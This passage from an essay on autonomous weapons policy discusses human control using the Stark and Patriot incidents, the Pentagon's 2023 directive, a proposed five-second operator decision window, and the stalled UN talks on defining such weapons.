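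The weaker version is persuasive, but Deveraux's goes too far. By his standard, the Patriot crews of 2003 were in control when their interceptor flew toward a Navy jet, since people had built the system and set its mode. His argument establishes that somebody is responsible for what a weapon does, but a person can be responsible for something he can't control. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" gave the kind of early order that is supposed to count as control, but he didn't understand what it would do. The 2023 directive addresses this mistake by requiring a weapon's controls to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform by itself.

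Deveraux is more convincing on the practical point that the directive contains a lot about how to develop and approve autonomous weapons but little about how commanders should use them. He would fill the gap with trained and certified operators, clear authority to activate a weapon, limits suited to each mission, and formal investigations when something goes wrong.

That gap would have mattered on Stark. The Navy had tested, approved and installed Phalanx, and no review of its design would have changed what happened on 17 May. The crew needed a clear understanding of who put the gun in which mode, and when. Deveraux also suggests a database of mishaps, like the one for aviation accidents. If it included successful engagements and each weapon's mode, it could begin to show whether automatic fire does better than a prepared crew.

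In its paper, ARI proposes that Congress guarantee the operator at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that have to react quickly would be exempt.

The exemption is broader than necessary, given the time available against some targets. On Stark, a five-second window for the operator's decision would have fit easily into the 18 seconds that Phalanx leaves between locking on to an Exocet and opening fire. Against a missile three times as fast, the gap is six seconds, which is just enough for one decision, but a second missile needing its own five seconds would get through. Against a propeller-driven drone, the operator would have minutes. An exemption for a whole class of weapons is simpler to write into law than one that depends on the target, but it removes the operator's decision even when there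 is time for it.

Five seconds may also be too short for a considered decision. The Navy's engineers estimated that a typical manual decision takes 15 seconds. An operator who already expects an attack could use the time well, but one who has just looked up from something else would probably approve whatever recommendation is on the screen.

Human Rights Watch made a broader complaint. It accepted that the 2023 directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having rules, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, security and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. Horowitz would reply that the directive holds these weapons to the same standards as every other weapon, and that one that could not comply with the laws of war would fail its legal review. That reply deals with weapons that are unlawful by design, but it does less to address a tired or confused crew using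 a lawful weapon badly, which is how most of the accidents in naval air defense have happened.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have been debating these questions for nearly a decade in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. According to Deveraux, as of January 2026 they had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, on what must happen before someone activates one, on how much influence a person must have over it, or on which tactical situations justify its use.

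Ship defense makes it difficult to define autonomous weapons for a ban. The United States has given the UN its own definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, and Phalanx in automatic mode fits it. A treaty banning everything that meets that definition would prohibit a setting that many navies regard as essential. Campaigners have instead asked for "meaningful human control". Horowitz writes that the United States has consistently opposed this phrase, which in his view implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

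Negotiators could solve the problem by exempting defensive weapons, as the Pentagon did in 2012. They would then have to define "defensive", and the American experience suggests that its meaning can expand. The term first covered guns and missiles aboard crewed ships. Under the 2023 text, an automatic gun on an uncrewed boat would count as defensive even if the boat were on its way to attack a harbor, as long as the gun fired only at equipment to protect the boat and an operator somewhere could stop it.
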